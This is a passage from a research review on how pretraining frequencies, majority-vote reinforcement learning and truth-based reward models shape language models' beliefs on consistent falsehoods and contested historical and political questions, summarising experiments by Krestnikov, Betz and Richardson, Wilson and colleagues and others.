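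In one version of the corpus, each wrong solution contained a random error, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, all the wrong solutions to problems of one type followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. A model can learn that rule and use it to predict the wrong answer to a problem it has never seen, which it cannot do with random errors.

Krestnikov measured how much probability the trained model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total for all the solutions that the corpus generator could have written:

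$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

With random errors, the sum covers an average of 12 possible wrong solutions per problem. Half the solutions in the corpus are correct, so a model that only reproduces frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many forms the error can take. The table gives the results in per cent for four model sizes, from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters.

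| Wrong solutions in the corpus | 3.5M | 12M | 26M | 86M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 18.6 | 31.6 | 44.1 | 59.0 |
| One false rule | 43.5 | 45.8 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| One false rule, solutions of equal length only | 46.7 | 48.3 | 48.1 | 49.3 |

When the competing solutions contained random errors, the largest of these models assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution, nine points more than its frequency would explain. The result was 59.4% with a second corpus made by a different generator. The smaller models' low scores are harder to interpret because those models put a lot of probability on strings that never occurred in training. In a related arithmetic test with no false rule in the corpus, where the ideal score is 100%, the smallest model scored 64.1% and the largest 99.7%.

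The correct solution had no advantage over one false rule at any size. The scores fall slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions averaged about half a character shorter, and models tend to assign shorter strings more probability. When Krestnikov kept only the problems whose two solutions had the same length, the scores moved closer to 50%.

The result also held for ordinary prose. Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and changed the names in half of the training text by one fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on the mixture gave the original paragraph a higher probability than the altered one in only 45.9% to 48.7% of test pairs.

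One false rule did receive less probability than the correct one. It changed only the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct, and at 86 million parameters the correct solution got 55.6%. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this exception, so it remains unclear which properties of a false rule let it receive as much probability as the correct one.

A further experiment used models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The wrong answers looked varied, but the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten fixed amounts was added to the true product. The correct solution's share was between 54.5% and 56.8% with random errors, and between 43.1% and 44.7% with this hidden pattern. This suggests that models discount errors because they can't predict them, rather than because the errors are false. However, the two corpora contained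 different problems, and a share below 50% could mean only that the model was less sure of the correct answer. In the 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer still got 65% of the probability when Krestnikov compared it only with the wrong answer that the pattern selected.

### What the usual comparison got wrong

Researchers usually test models trained on contradictory texts by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer. This comparison is biased toward the correct answer when the error can take several forms. Suppose half the answers in a corpus are correct and the rest are split equally among ten wrong ones. A model that only reproduces these frequencies gives 50% of its probability to the correct answer and 5% to each wrong one, so it rates the correct answer as more probable in every comparison. In Krestnikov's main experiment, the 86-million-parameter model rated the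 correct solution as more probable in 87.4% of such comparisons, while that solution's share of the probability was 59.0%.

Krestnikov withdrew three claims from the first version of the paper after adopting the new measure. One was that a model's preference for the truth grows as the false system takes longer to describe. The reasoning was that training compresses text, so a complicated set of falsehoods should be harder to compress than a simple truth. The first version supported this claim with a corpus in which each wrong solution followed one of several false rules, chosen at random. Adding a second false rule raised the correct answer's success rate in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability barely changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second rule had only divided the probability of the wrong answers between two strings.

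A later test used a single false rule that stored 1 to 64 constants. As the number of constants increased, the share against the one wrong answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8% at the largest size. Against all the wrong answers the rule could produce, it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments, not as a measured mechanism.

The other two withdrawn claims were that the preference for correct answers appears at every model size, and that models assign a lower probability to the truth than to a consistent false rule because text that follows the rule is simpler. The difference in length explains the lower probability.

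The same mistake is easy to make with contested questions. Suppose a model gives 40% of its probability to German responsibility for the First World War and 10% to each of six other explanations. German responsibility gets four times the probability of any single rival, but the rivals together get 60%. A researcher who compared only two explanations at a time would overstate how far the model favoured the leading one.

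### When one answer is more common

Krestnikov also varied the proportions. When a consistent false system made up 60% of the corpus, the smallest model ranked the false answer above the correct one in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs. The pairwise measure is fair here because each problem has only one false answer, but it counts how often the false answer ranks first, not how much probability it gets. A model that gave the false answer a probability of exactly 60% on every problem would rank it first in every pair. The 72% result therefore shows that the model follows frequency, but not that it amplifies the majority.

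Scattered errors did not have this effect. With four randomly corrupted solutions for each correct one, correct solutions made up 20% of the corpus, yet the 86-million-parameter model gave them 36.1% of the probability. The figure was 31.4% when Krestnikov counted only problems with solutions of equal length. A consistent minority can thus get more than its proportional share of the probability when the competing solutions are inconsistent with one another.

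Always choosing the most probable continuation can turn a small lead into a large one, so a position with 60% of the probability may appear in every answer. Krestnikov generated solutions this way and found that the largest model solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with one false rule. Part of that gap may arise because random errors divide probability among many wrong answers, so the correct answer can come first without becoming more probable.

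Studies of ordinary corpora also find that frequency matters, though they cannot control it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that models are more likely to recall a fact correctly the more often it appears in the corpus, and that this relationship emerges early in pretraining. For well-established facts, then, frequency mostly helps. On political questions, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.88 across policy issues between the stances in training data and those that models express. The correlation would be just as high if every model doubled the lean in its data, so it does not show whether models reproduce that lean or amplify it.

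### A simulated society of authors

Mathematical problems have correct answers, but a corpus on a contested question may contain only opinions. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, built corpora that contain only opinions. They simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors, each of whom had a consistent ranking of some of 200 items. The items could be thought of as tennis players ranked by height. The simulated authors wrote in an artificial language whose only sentences state that one item ranks above or below another. They wrote only what they believed, and their texts included simple arguments, such as "a is taller than b, b is taller than c, so a is taller than c".

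Each society produced 101,000 texts, with equal contributions from its authors. Betz and Richardson trained a new model on each society's texts, then hid the relation in a sentence and read the probability that the model gave each way of filling the gap. They treated this probability as the model's degree of belief and compared it with the authors' vote on the sentence $s$:

$$VR(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i(s)$$

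Here $v_i(s)$ is 1 if author $i$ believes sentence $s$ and can express it, 0 if the author believes its negation and can express that, and 1/2 otherwise.

The models' beliefs about each sentence roughly followed these votes. When more than two thirds of the authors took a side on a sentence, the typical gap between belief and vote was 0.10 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was much wider when few authors did. Because every author wrote the same amount, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of authors from that of the number of texts.

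Voting on each sentence separately can produce contradictions even when every voter is consistent. Philosophers and social choice theorists call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose three historians rank three powers by their responsibility for the First World War.

| Historian | Most responsible | Second | Least responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Germany | Austria-Hungary | Russia |
| B | Austria-Hungary | Russia | Germany |
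| C | Russia | Germany | Austria-Hungary |

Two of the three place Germany above Austria-Hungary, two place Austria-Hungary above Russia, and two place Russia above Germany. Each of these statements has majority support, but they cannot all be true.

Disputes over definitions can produce the same result. Suppose one scholar calls a massacre genocide because she believes that the victims belonged to a group protected by the Genocide Convention and that the killers intended to destroy that group. A second accepts the first condition but denies the intent. A third accepts the intent but regards the victims as a political group, which the Convention does not protect. Two of the three scholars accept each condition, but two reject the conclusion that follows from both conditions. Each scholar is consistent, but a model that learned each majority view separately would contradict itself.

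Betz and Richardson looked for such contradictions in sets of three sentences that cannot all be true. They counted a violation whenever the two lowest degrees of belief in a set added up to more than 1. In the example of the three powers, each belief would be two thirds, so the sum would be four thirds. Some models violated this constraint in as many as one in five sets. Models tended to have more violations when the authors' votes had more (the correlation was 0.54), which supports the view that the contradictions come from aggregating votes sentence by sentence.

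A verifier that checks claims one at a time against reference answers that record majority opinion will pass all three claims about 1914 and miss the contradiction. Restoring consistency requires giving up at least one claim that most authors accept.

Betz and Richardson reduced the contradictions by training each model on texts it had generated, starting from sentences in which it had high confidence. In one group of societies, the rate of violations fell from about 15% to less than 4%. Further training on the original corpus had no comparable effect. But the simulation contains no true ranking, so there is no way to know whether the more consistent beliefs were also more accurate.

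Most of the models also had stronger beliefs than the votes justified. At least part of this confidence seems to have a source other than amplification of the votes, because the models were also fairly confident about sentences that no author addressed. The vote on those sentences is one half by definition, but the models' beliefs typically differed from one half by 0.34 to 0.44. Some of those beliefs may have been reasonable inferences from related sentences. In societies with many authors who disagreed strongly, the models' beliefs were closer to one half than the votes were.

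### Scripted news and copied text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real political disagreement. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, an open model that had seen very little Chinese text, on three alternative sets of Chinese documents. The first contained news articles that the government had scripted. The second contained other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date. The third was a sample of general Chinese web text, from which the researchers had removed documents matching state-scripted or state-curated material. All versions then received the same English instruction tuning.

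The researchers asked each version 144 questions about Chinese politics, and another language model judged whether its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democracy, not an autocracy, but after the same amount of general web text it still described China as autocratic.

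This is probably consensus bias, because newspapers that print versions of one government script are not independent sources. But the experiment does not measure its size, because the 80% figure is how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. The model was also trained on the scripted articles last, and recent texts tend to influence a model more than earlier ones. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how closely this training resembles that of commercial models.

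Such text is common in the corpora that developers use. In CulturaX, a public collection of web pages, Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million Chinese documents to articles that the state had scripted or selected. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but up to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. CulturaX had already been deduplicated, but many partial copies evidently remained. Only 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would also have left most of them.

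A model could discount repetition by considering where a claim comes from. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information from invented sources. The models tended to favour governments and newspapers over individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), which also places competing answers in the prompt, no model consistently relied on the correct source. Llama models favoured whichever source came first, and GPT-4o often favoured the last.

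In these two experiments, a trained model reads the text in a prompt, so they do not show how pretraining weighs sources. They are directly relevant to falsification-based signals, because a verifier that reads retrieved web pages also reads them in a prompt and may mistake copies of one report for confirmation. A model that represented who said what would have a better basis for discounting the copies.

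### From false rules to rival histories

Rival historical accounts resemble Krestnikov's consistent false rules more than his random errors. Someone who knows whether a book blames Germany or Russia for the First World War can predict much of what it will say about the mobilisations of July 1914. If the mathematical results carry over to history, pretraining will not filter out a mistaken but consistent account, and the balance between accounts will depend heavily on how often each appears. A position with organised supporters who repeat the same arguments would do better than an equal number of dissenters who each propose something different. However, the correct answer in Krestnikov's main experiments was always the consistent one. They did not include the opposite case, which may be more common in history, where a consistent official story competes with accurate but scattered testimony.

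Results for historical accounts may also differ from those for algebra. Historical accounts share most of their dates and documents and disagree about causes and emphasis, whereas a false rule in algebra gives a definite wrong answer each time. An account of the past must also fit other things the model has learned, such as railway timetables or casualty records. In a preliminary experiment by Krestnikov, adding steps that checked a solution against another area of mathematics raised the correct answer's success against a consistent false rule from 47% to 71% of pairs in the smallest model and from 51% to 61% in the largest. Krestnikov did not compute the probability shares for this experiment, so the improvement is uncertain.

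Neither Krestnikov nor Betz and Richardson tested real historical disputes, and Krestnikov explicitly leaves open what happens with competing systems of real-world knowledge. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) comes a little closer by continuing pretraining on conflicting passages, including some about facts that vary by viewpoint. It creates each conflict by replacing one answer with another in the same passage, so the two versions lack the differences in evidence and argument found between rival histories. A closer test would use two complete accounts of an invented war, written by many authors from a shared archive. Researchers could then vary the number of independent authors separately from the number of copies, and see whether the model follows the account with more authors or the one with more copies.

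## Reinforcement learning experiments that reward agreement

A majority-vote reward trains a model on the leanings it acquired in pretraining. For a single question taken alone, it pushes the probability of the model's most common answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Yet on mathematical problems, it often improves a model nearly as much as training with an answer key does. The likely reason for this also suggests why the improvement may not extend to contested questions.

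### How the training works

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on the same unlabelled questions that it has to answer. Each round has three steps:

1. The model writes several responses to a question, typically 64.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most frequent one as the label.
3. Responses that match the label earn the reward, and the updated model votes again in the next round.

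Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, describe a case in which 18 of 32 responses share a wrong answer, 10 are right and 4 give other wrong answers. The 18 responses earn the reward because they form the majority. After the usual rescaling within the group, each gets an upward push of about 0.9, and every other response, including the right ones, gets a downward push of about 1.1. With an answer key, each right response would have got about +1.5 and each wrong one about −0.7.

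The vote does less damage when wrong answers are scattered. If a wrong answer wins with only 5 of 32 votes and no response is correct, the other 27 responses still correctly receive zero reward. This helps explain why Shen and colleagues found that about 94% of rewards were correct when they trained a small mathematical model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. That figure did not improve as training went on, however, and in the last stretch of training 82% of the mistaken rewards went to wrong answers. This protection is weaker for a historical question with two or three established positions than for a problem with hundreds of possible wrong numbers.

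### Why wrong labels can cancel out

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) give the most detailed explanation of why the method works. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, twice from the same starting point, once using the true answers and once using majority votes. Each step drew 256 problems from a collection of about 29,000, with 16 responses per problem, and both runs used the same problems in the same order.

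They then tested the model on MATH-500, which was almost entirely separate from the training problems. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would have corrected. The model had never voted on these problems during training, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

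This can happen because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. For each problem, the rewards determine a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters. Each training step adds up the gradients for the whole batch and changes the parameters once. In a smaller Qwen3 model, a step along a problem's own gradient changed the output on that problem only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another problem's gradient. In the Qwen3 models, with 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in its output. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the figure was 0.83% with a batch of 64.

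A wrong label therefore has little influence on its own problem. Wilson and colleagues examined 76 problems in the first training batch on which the majority answer was wrong. They estimated that the combined training step still raised the chance of a right answer on 82% of these problems.

What matters is whether the errors from many problems add up. Let $G_{\text{true}}$ be the batch's combined gradient with true labels and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the one with majority votes. Wilson and colleagues write

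$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-s)\,G_{\text{true}}+E_\perp,$$

where $E_\perp$ is at right angles to $G_{\text{true}}$. The number $s$ is the shrinkage, the fraction of the true-label step that the vote fails to deliver. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate. The misdirection, $R=\|E_\perp\|/\|G_{\text{true}}\|$, measures how much of the step goes somewhere else. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions, is

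$$\cos(G_{\text{vote}},G_{\text{true}})=\frac{1-s}{\sqrt{(1-s)^2+R^2}}.$$

After 20 steps of majority-vote training, shrinkage was 0.02 and misdirection was 0.24. The cosine was therefore 0.97, an angle of 14 degrees.

Misdirection depends on the number of problems in the batch, $B$, and the share with wrong labels, $\varepsilon$. It also depends on how closely the gradients of different problems align. If $\rho_e$ is the average alignment of the errors, $\rho_g$ that of the true-label gradients, and $a_e$ and $a_g$ are their typical sizes, then

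$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{a_e^2}{a_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Suppose that 30% of labels are wrong, that errors and true-label gradients are equally large, and that $\rho_g$ is 0.022, a value Wilson and colleagues measured before training on problems with a correct majority. If the errors have no shared direction, misdirection is 0.21 with a batch of 256 problems and 0.04 with 10,000. If the errors are coherent, meaning that they share a direction, and they align as strongly as the true-label gradients do, misdirection is 0.35 with 256 problems and never falls below 0.30, however large the batch.

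### Error structure and error rate

To test this account, Wilson and colleagues changed some of the true rewards and measured how the direction of the update changed. They reversed rewards either at random or by a shared rule, which marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong responses as correct. The table shows the estimated cosine between each resulting update and the true-label update for a very large batch. All the updates use the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

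| Share of rewards reversed | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 come from sampling error. The result for random errors at 30% was too noisy for a confidence interval, but a calculation gives the same prediction. If each reward is reversed with probability $\varepsilon$, a right response earns $1-\varepsilon$ on average and a wrong one earns $\varepsilon$. The gap shrinks from 1 to $1-2\varepsilon$, so at 30% the expected step is 40% as long but points the same way. Under the shared rule, the same error rate turned the update slightly away from the right answers, because the mistakes favoured short responses on every problem.

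In mathematics, majority-vote errors behaved like random errors. On problems where the majority answer was wrong, the errors from two problems had an average cosine of 0.0002, compared with 0.0066 for true-label gradients and 0.0007 for a random reward. Across five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the estimated cosine between the majority-vote and true-label updates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013.

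Rewards that favoured one kind of response on every problem did slightly worse. Rewarding the answer from a randomly chosen response, which on average rewards each answer in proportion to its frequency, gave a cosine of 0.96. In the formulas, this kind of reward strongly amplifies the majority position. It did only slightly worse here, probably because frequent answers are often right in mathematics.

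Even so, training on true labels produced a better model than training on majority votes. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the majority answer on MATH-500 had risen from 0.747 to 0.772 with majority votes and to 0.845 with true labels. The accuracy of single responses rose by similar amounts, 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true labels. Majority-vote training therefore mostly taught the model to give, in one attempt, the answer that a vote would already have selected. Doubling the batch did not close the gap in majority accuracy. Errors from different training steps were also slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.030 compared with 0.001 for a random reward, so they accumulated a little faster than independent errors would.

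Agreement also increased when training used true labels. In that run, the share of responses that gave the leading answer rose from 38% at the first step to 51% at step 20. The leading answer was right on 34% of problems at the first step and 32% at step 20. The problems differed from step to step, so the comparison is rough. When training used majority votes, though, the share of responses that gave a wrong leading answer also grew. The gap between the average majority-vote reward and true accuracy widened from 9 to 15 points, while with true labels it stayed at 9 to 10.

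The training runs were short, used one model and had no penalty for departing from the starting model. Wilson and colleagues also point out that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The gradient measurements across two model families are stronger evidence than the accuracy gains.

### How minority answers disappear

A model's average accuracy can rise while it gets worse on many individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each problem as they trained three models on competition mathematics. Overall, 44.5% of problems were solvable before training and remained so, while the models got worse on 21.6% and learned only 0.7% from scratch. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8% of problems, although its average accuracy rose. The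 stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8%.

Where losses occurred, the leading answer at first often changed from one step to the next, and right answers still won many votes. Then one answer took over and the changes stopped. Among the MATH-500 problems on which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up worse or was always wrong, the right answer won about 58% of votes near the start and almost none in the final third of training. Lin and colleagues chose these problems by their outcome, so some decline was inevitable. Problems that had got worse rarely recovered, which is more informative than the decline itself.

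These results look very different from the 13 corrected majorities in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, but the training also differed. Lin and colleagues trained repeatedly on a fixed set of test problems, whereas Wilson and colleagues drew from a large collection and stopped after 26 steps. Wilson and colleagues expect majority-vote training to fail when the same prompts are repeated until errors on them accumulate. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying only the repetition, and the models also differed in ability.

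Multiple-choice questions make it easier to see why one answer takes over. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) used 500 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. They trained three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and counted a question as locked once one option reached a probability of 95%. In the sets they kept training for 300 steps, the models' answers did not later change on any of the 1,792 locked questions.

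The early votes matter because they are small samples. If two answers are close, the runner-up can win a few rounds by luck, and each win raises its chance of winning again. When each answer has its own adjustable parameter, Hwang and colleagues show that the runner-up's chance of taking over is approximately

$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx\Pr\!\left(Y>\frac{g}{\bar{\sigma}\sqrt{\eta}}\right).$$

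Here $Y$ is standard normal, $g$ is the log ratio of the two starting probabilities, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\bar{\sigma}$ measures the accumulated noise in the votes. A smaller lead or a larger step size gives the runner-up a better chance.

That simple formula predicted real training badly, because lowering the probability of a third answer can also change the balance between the two leaders. Hwang and colleagues therefore measured these interactions before training and used them to simulate the votes. The simulations' predictions had Brier scores 0.057 to 0.084 lower than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. When 64 questions shared a training run, the initial leader won on 68% of them, compared with 83% when each question had its own run.

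This experiment applies to contested questions more directly than the mathematical ones do, because neither the reward nor the prediction uses an answer key. Suppose a model has to choose from a fixed list of explanations for the First World War. Repeated majority-vote training would probably make it almost certain of one of them. Usually that would be the explanation it initially favoured, but sometimes a few early samples would shift it towards a minority explanation. The training could therefore create unjustified certainty without always reinforcing the majority view in the training corpus. The results may differ for longer written answers, since Hwang and colleagues studied only single-letter answers.

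Majority-vote training can also lower average accuracy. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward, becomes more frequent and then wins by a larger margin. In the paper's mathematical tests, the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rose sharply with difficulty. On puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie, majority-vote training reduced a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%.

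### What the repairs need

Some proposed repairs use only the model's own responses, while others add outside information. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) is of the first kind and replaces the simple count with a graph of responses. The table compares it with three other repairs.

| Repair | Change to the vote | Outside information | Main result against plain majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Weakens unstable rewards, protects some minority answers and skips many locked questions | None | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averages 29.2% instead of 24.1% |
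| Mehrish and Vascon | Gives more weight to confident responses with similar reasoning | None | Average gain over the untrained model of 21.7 points instead of 20.4 |
| Liao and colleagues | Gives extra votes to responses that pass a check | A program's output or a logic solver's result | 20.8% instead of 15.8% on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest |
| Shen and colleagues | Uses a trained checker to accept the leading answer, try the runner-up or abstain | True answers to a separate set of questions | Higher accuracy in all nine set-ups |

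Lin and colleagues treat frequent changes in the leading answer as a warning, which requires no answer key. While the leader keeps changing, their method gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. This reward would rarely help the minority positions in the invented 1914 example. With 64 responses and shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the leading position would lose the overall vote less than 1% of the time, so the leader would hardly ever change and the reward would not begin. Even if it did, the 10% position would usually have too few votes to qualify.

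In the graph built by Mehrish and Vascon, only responses with the same final answer are connected. The connection is stronger when their reasoning uses similar wording and when the model gave their words a high probability. An iterative procedure then shifts weight towards the group whose members support one another most strongly. It starts with equal weight on every response, so a larger group has an advantage. Before confidence enters the calculation, a correct group of $n$ responses beats a wrong group of $m$ only if

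$$c_{\text{correct}}>\frac{m-1}{n-1}\,c_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $c$ is the strength of the connections within each group. Eight correct responses against 24 wrong ones would need connections about 3.3 times as strong. Confidence can lower this threshold below 1 if the correct responses are sufficiently more confident, but it raises the threshold if the wrong ones are. On a contested question, a model may well be most confident when it repeats a familiar account in familiar words. The graph would then treat near-copies as mutual support and favour the corpus majority even more.

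Liao and colleagues use evidence other than the model's votes. A second language model turns the reasoning in each response into a short program, whose result confirms or contradicts the final answer. In their best setting for one model, a confirmed response counts as five votes. In the earlier case of 18 wrong responses and 10 right ones, if the check confirmed five of the right responses and none of the wrong ones, the right answer would win by 30 votes to 18. For the truth-teller puzzles, a logic solver did the checking, and accuracy reached 78.5%. The checks need not be perfect. One checking model judged only 73.2% of responses correctly, and giving confirmed responses extra votes worked better than discarding every unconfirmed response.

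A program cannot compute who was responsible for the First World War. Liao and colleagues suggest extending the method to retrieval systems, but the majority would keep its advantage on questions that documents cannot settle. If the check refutes none of the positions, every response gets the same extra votes and the most common position still wins. Treating unrefuted positions equally is therefore not neutral when it only adds weight to a majority vote.

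Shen and colleagues use true answers to train a checker, concentrating on cases where the majority answer is wrong or a minority answer is right, then freeze it and use it on different questions. On one fixed set of 92,160 responses, this reduced mistaken rewards from 5,100 to 3,365. A historian could label wrong dates and invented quotations, but could not provide an uncontested answer about who was responsible for a war. For such contested questions, the option to abstain is more promising, because giving every response a reward of zero removes the question's direct push towards any position.

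### Shared misconceptions

Wilson and colleagues predict that true labels will have their largest advantage over majority votes where people widely share misconceptions. Mistakes on different algebra problems usually have little in common, but a patriotic account of a country's past can affect answers about several wars, treaties and borders. If that account is mistaken and the model usually repeats it, the wrong labels on those questions could all push the parameters in a similar direction. More questions would not cancel such errors, just as pretraining did not filter out a consistent false rule in Krestnikov's experiments.

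In mathematics, the influence of one problem on another helped the model correct wrong majority answers on problems it had not trained on, but in history it could then do harm by spreading a mistaken national perspective to questions that never appeared in training. This is still a prediction. The closest test reversed rewards according to response length, but it used mathematical problems and a shared rule that the researchers imposed themselves. The result supports the mechanism but does not show how strongly real historical misconceptions align.

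Where people disagree about values, researchers have no true-label gradient for measuring how far a reward misdirects training. They could still compare two updates on the same responses, one rewarding the majority position on each question and the other rewarding a position chosen at random from the serious alternatives. If the differences between these updates pointed in a similar direction across many questions, the majority rewards would be pushing the model towards a broader outlook as well as particular answers.

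## Experiments with rewards for truth and for moral judgement

Majority-vote training uses no outside evidence, so it cannot show what happens when a reward depends on documents or reference answers. The most direct test would be to train a language model with such a reward and record its positions on contested questions before and after. Nobody appears to have published this test, but existing experiments each cover part of it. Some researchers trained reward models on true and false statements and then used them to score political claims. Others trained models for factuality and tested them on questions with known answers. A third group trained models on moral dilemmas, using a rubric instead of an answer key.

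Some related studies show what the missing experiment would need. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences of training stages. It uses balanced data in every stage before the last, so most models enter the last stage without a strong preference for either of two groups. Training with a factuality reward could be that last stage. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) trains models on contested political topics, but it rewards balance. A judge places each answer on a five-point scale between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and the midpoint gets the highest reward regardless of which side has better evidence. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares successive versions of the open Olmo 3 models and finds no systematic change in their choices between gambles after training with verifiable rewards, but attitudes to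 risk are very different from views on a disputed border.

### Reward models trained on facts

The closest test is still an early one. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models, which score text but do not write answers. Each began as a Pythia model, from a family of open language models with public training data. The three sizes had 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model learned to score true statements above false ones using one of four datasets:

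- TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw false answers from language models;
- FEVER, which contains facts about entities taken from Wikipedia;
- SciQ, a set of science questions;
- 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini generated.

The researchers then used these models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements. For each pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap usually grew with model size.

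If each combination were a fair coin toss, at least 11 of 12 would favour the left about 0.3% of the time. But the combinations are not independent. All the models were pretrained on the same texts and scored the same political statements, so an oddity in the texts or the statements could have biased every result.

Fulay and colleagues also estimated how the lean varied by topic. Their regression has one general term for political leaning and an adjustment for each topic. The gaps below are the sum of the two, in units of reward. The right-hand column covers three public reward models that other developers had trained on human preferences. Its scale differs from the middle column's, so gaps can be compared only within a column.

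| Topic | Trained on facts | Trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | 0.23 to the left | 0.67 to the left |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 0.12 to the left | 0.54 to the left |
| Renewable energy | 0.11 to the left | 0.86 to the left |
| Climate change | 0.07 to the left | 1.37 to the left |
| Taxation | 0.03 to the right | 0.13 to the right |
| Death penalty | 0.15 to the right | 0.48 to the left |

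The models trained on facts leaned left, with the largest gap on labour unions and a gap on climate change close to the general one. If the lean came mainly from learning science, climate change should have shown one of the largest gaps.

### Rival explanations for the lean

Explicit political content in the training data is unlikely to be the main cause, because Fulay and colleagues removed the political examples before training the 12 combinations. They searched for such content with keywords and checked the matches by hand. It made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, including 35 SciQ examples about climate change and 10 FEVER examples about politicians. A separate search with GPT-3.5 also found little.

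Wording could also explain the lean. If false statements contained "not" more often and right-leaning statements did too, a reward model could learn to penalise the word. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple model that used only short word sequences. On the generated facts it leaned similarly to the larger models, so wording may well explain the result for that dataset. On the other three datasets, its scores had no clear relationship to the larger models' scores. This control can detect telltale phrases, but it would probably miss a cautious tone or a habit of qualifying claims.

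The political statements are a weaker part of the design. GPT-3.5 may have written more moderate or better-informed statements for the left than for the right, and a reward model might score such statements higher regardless of their politics. Fulay and colleagues audited the statements but acknowledge that generated text can introduce bias. Statements written by advocates on each side would make a better test.

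It is also possible that almost any further training would have produced a lean. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed models' scores on a popular political questionnaire, but that the political content of the fine-tuning data made no difference. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether training for truth causes more bias than training for something else. Repeating their experiment with the true and false labels swapped at random would help answer that.

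Finally, part of the lean may be justified. Political statements often combine a value with a factual premise, such as a prediction about how a higher minimum wage affects employment, and a reward model could be responding to the premise. Researchers could check this by separating pairs in which a document could refute one side from pairs that differ only in values. A lean in the second group would be harder to defend as factual knowledge.

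No direct replication seems to have appeared since 2024. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) offers indirect support, because in three families of open models the instruction-tuned versions were further left than the base versions. However, size had little effect on the political lean of the open instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning also has many aims, so comparing base and tuned versions cannot isolate the effect of training for truth.

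The experiment by Fulay and colleagues suggests that a reward learned from settled facts can favour one side on questions that those facts do not settle. It does not show that rewards for truth favour the corpus majority, because they did not count left-leaning and right-leaning positions in Pythia's training texts. They cite earlier research in which base models leaned somewhat to the right and moved left after fine-tuning. If that starting lean reflected the corpus, a truth reward that favoured the left would move a model away from the majority position.

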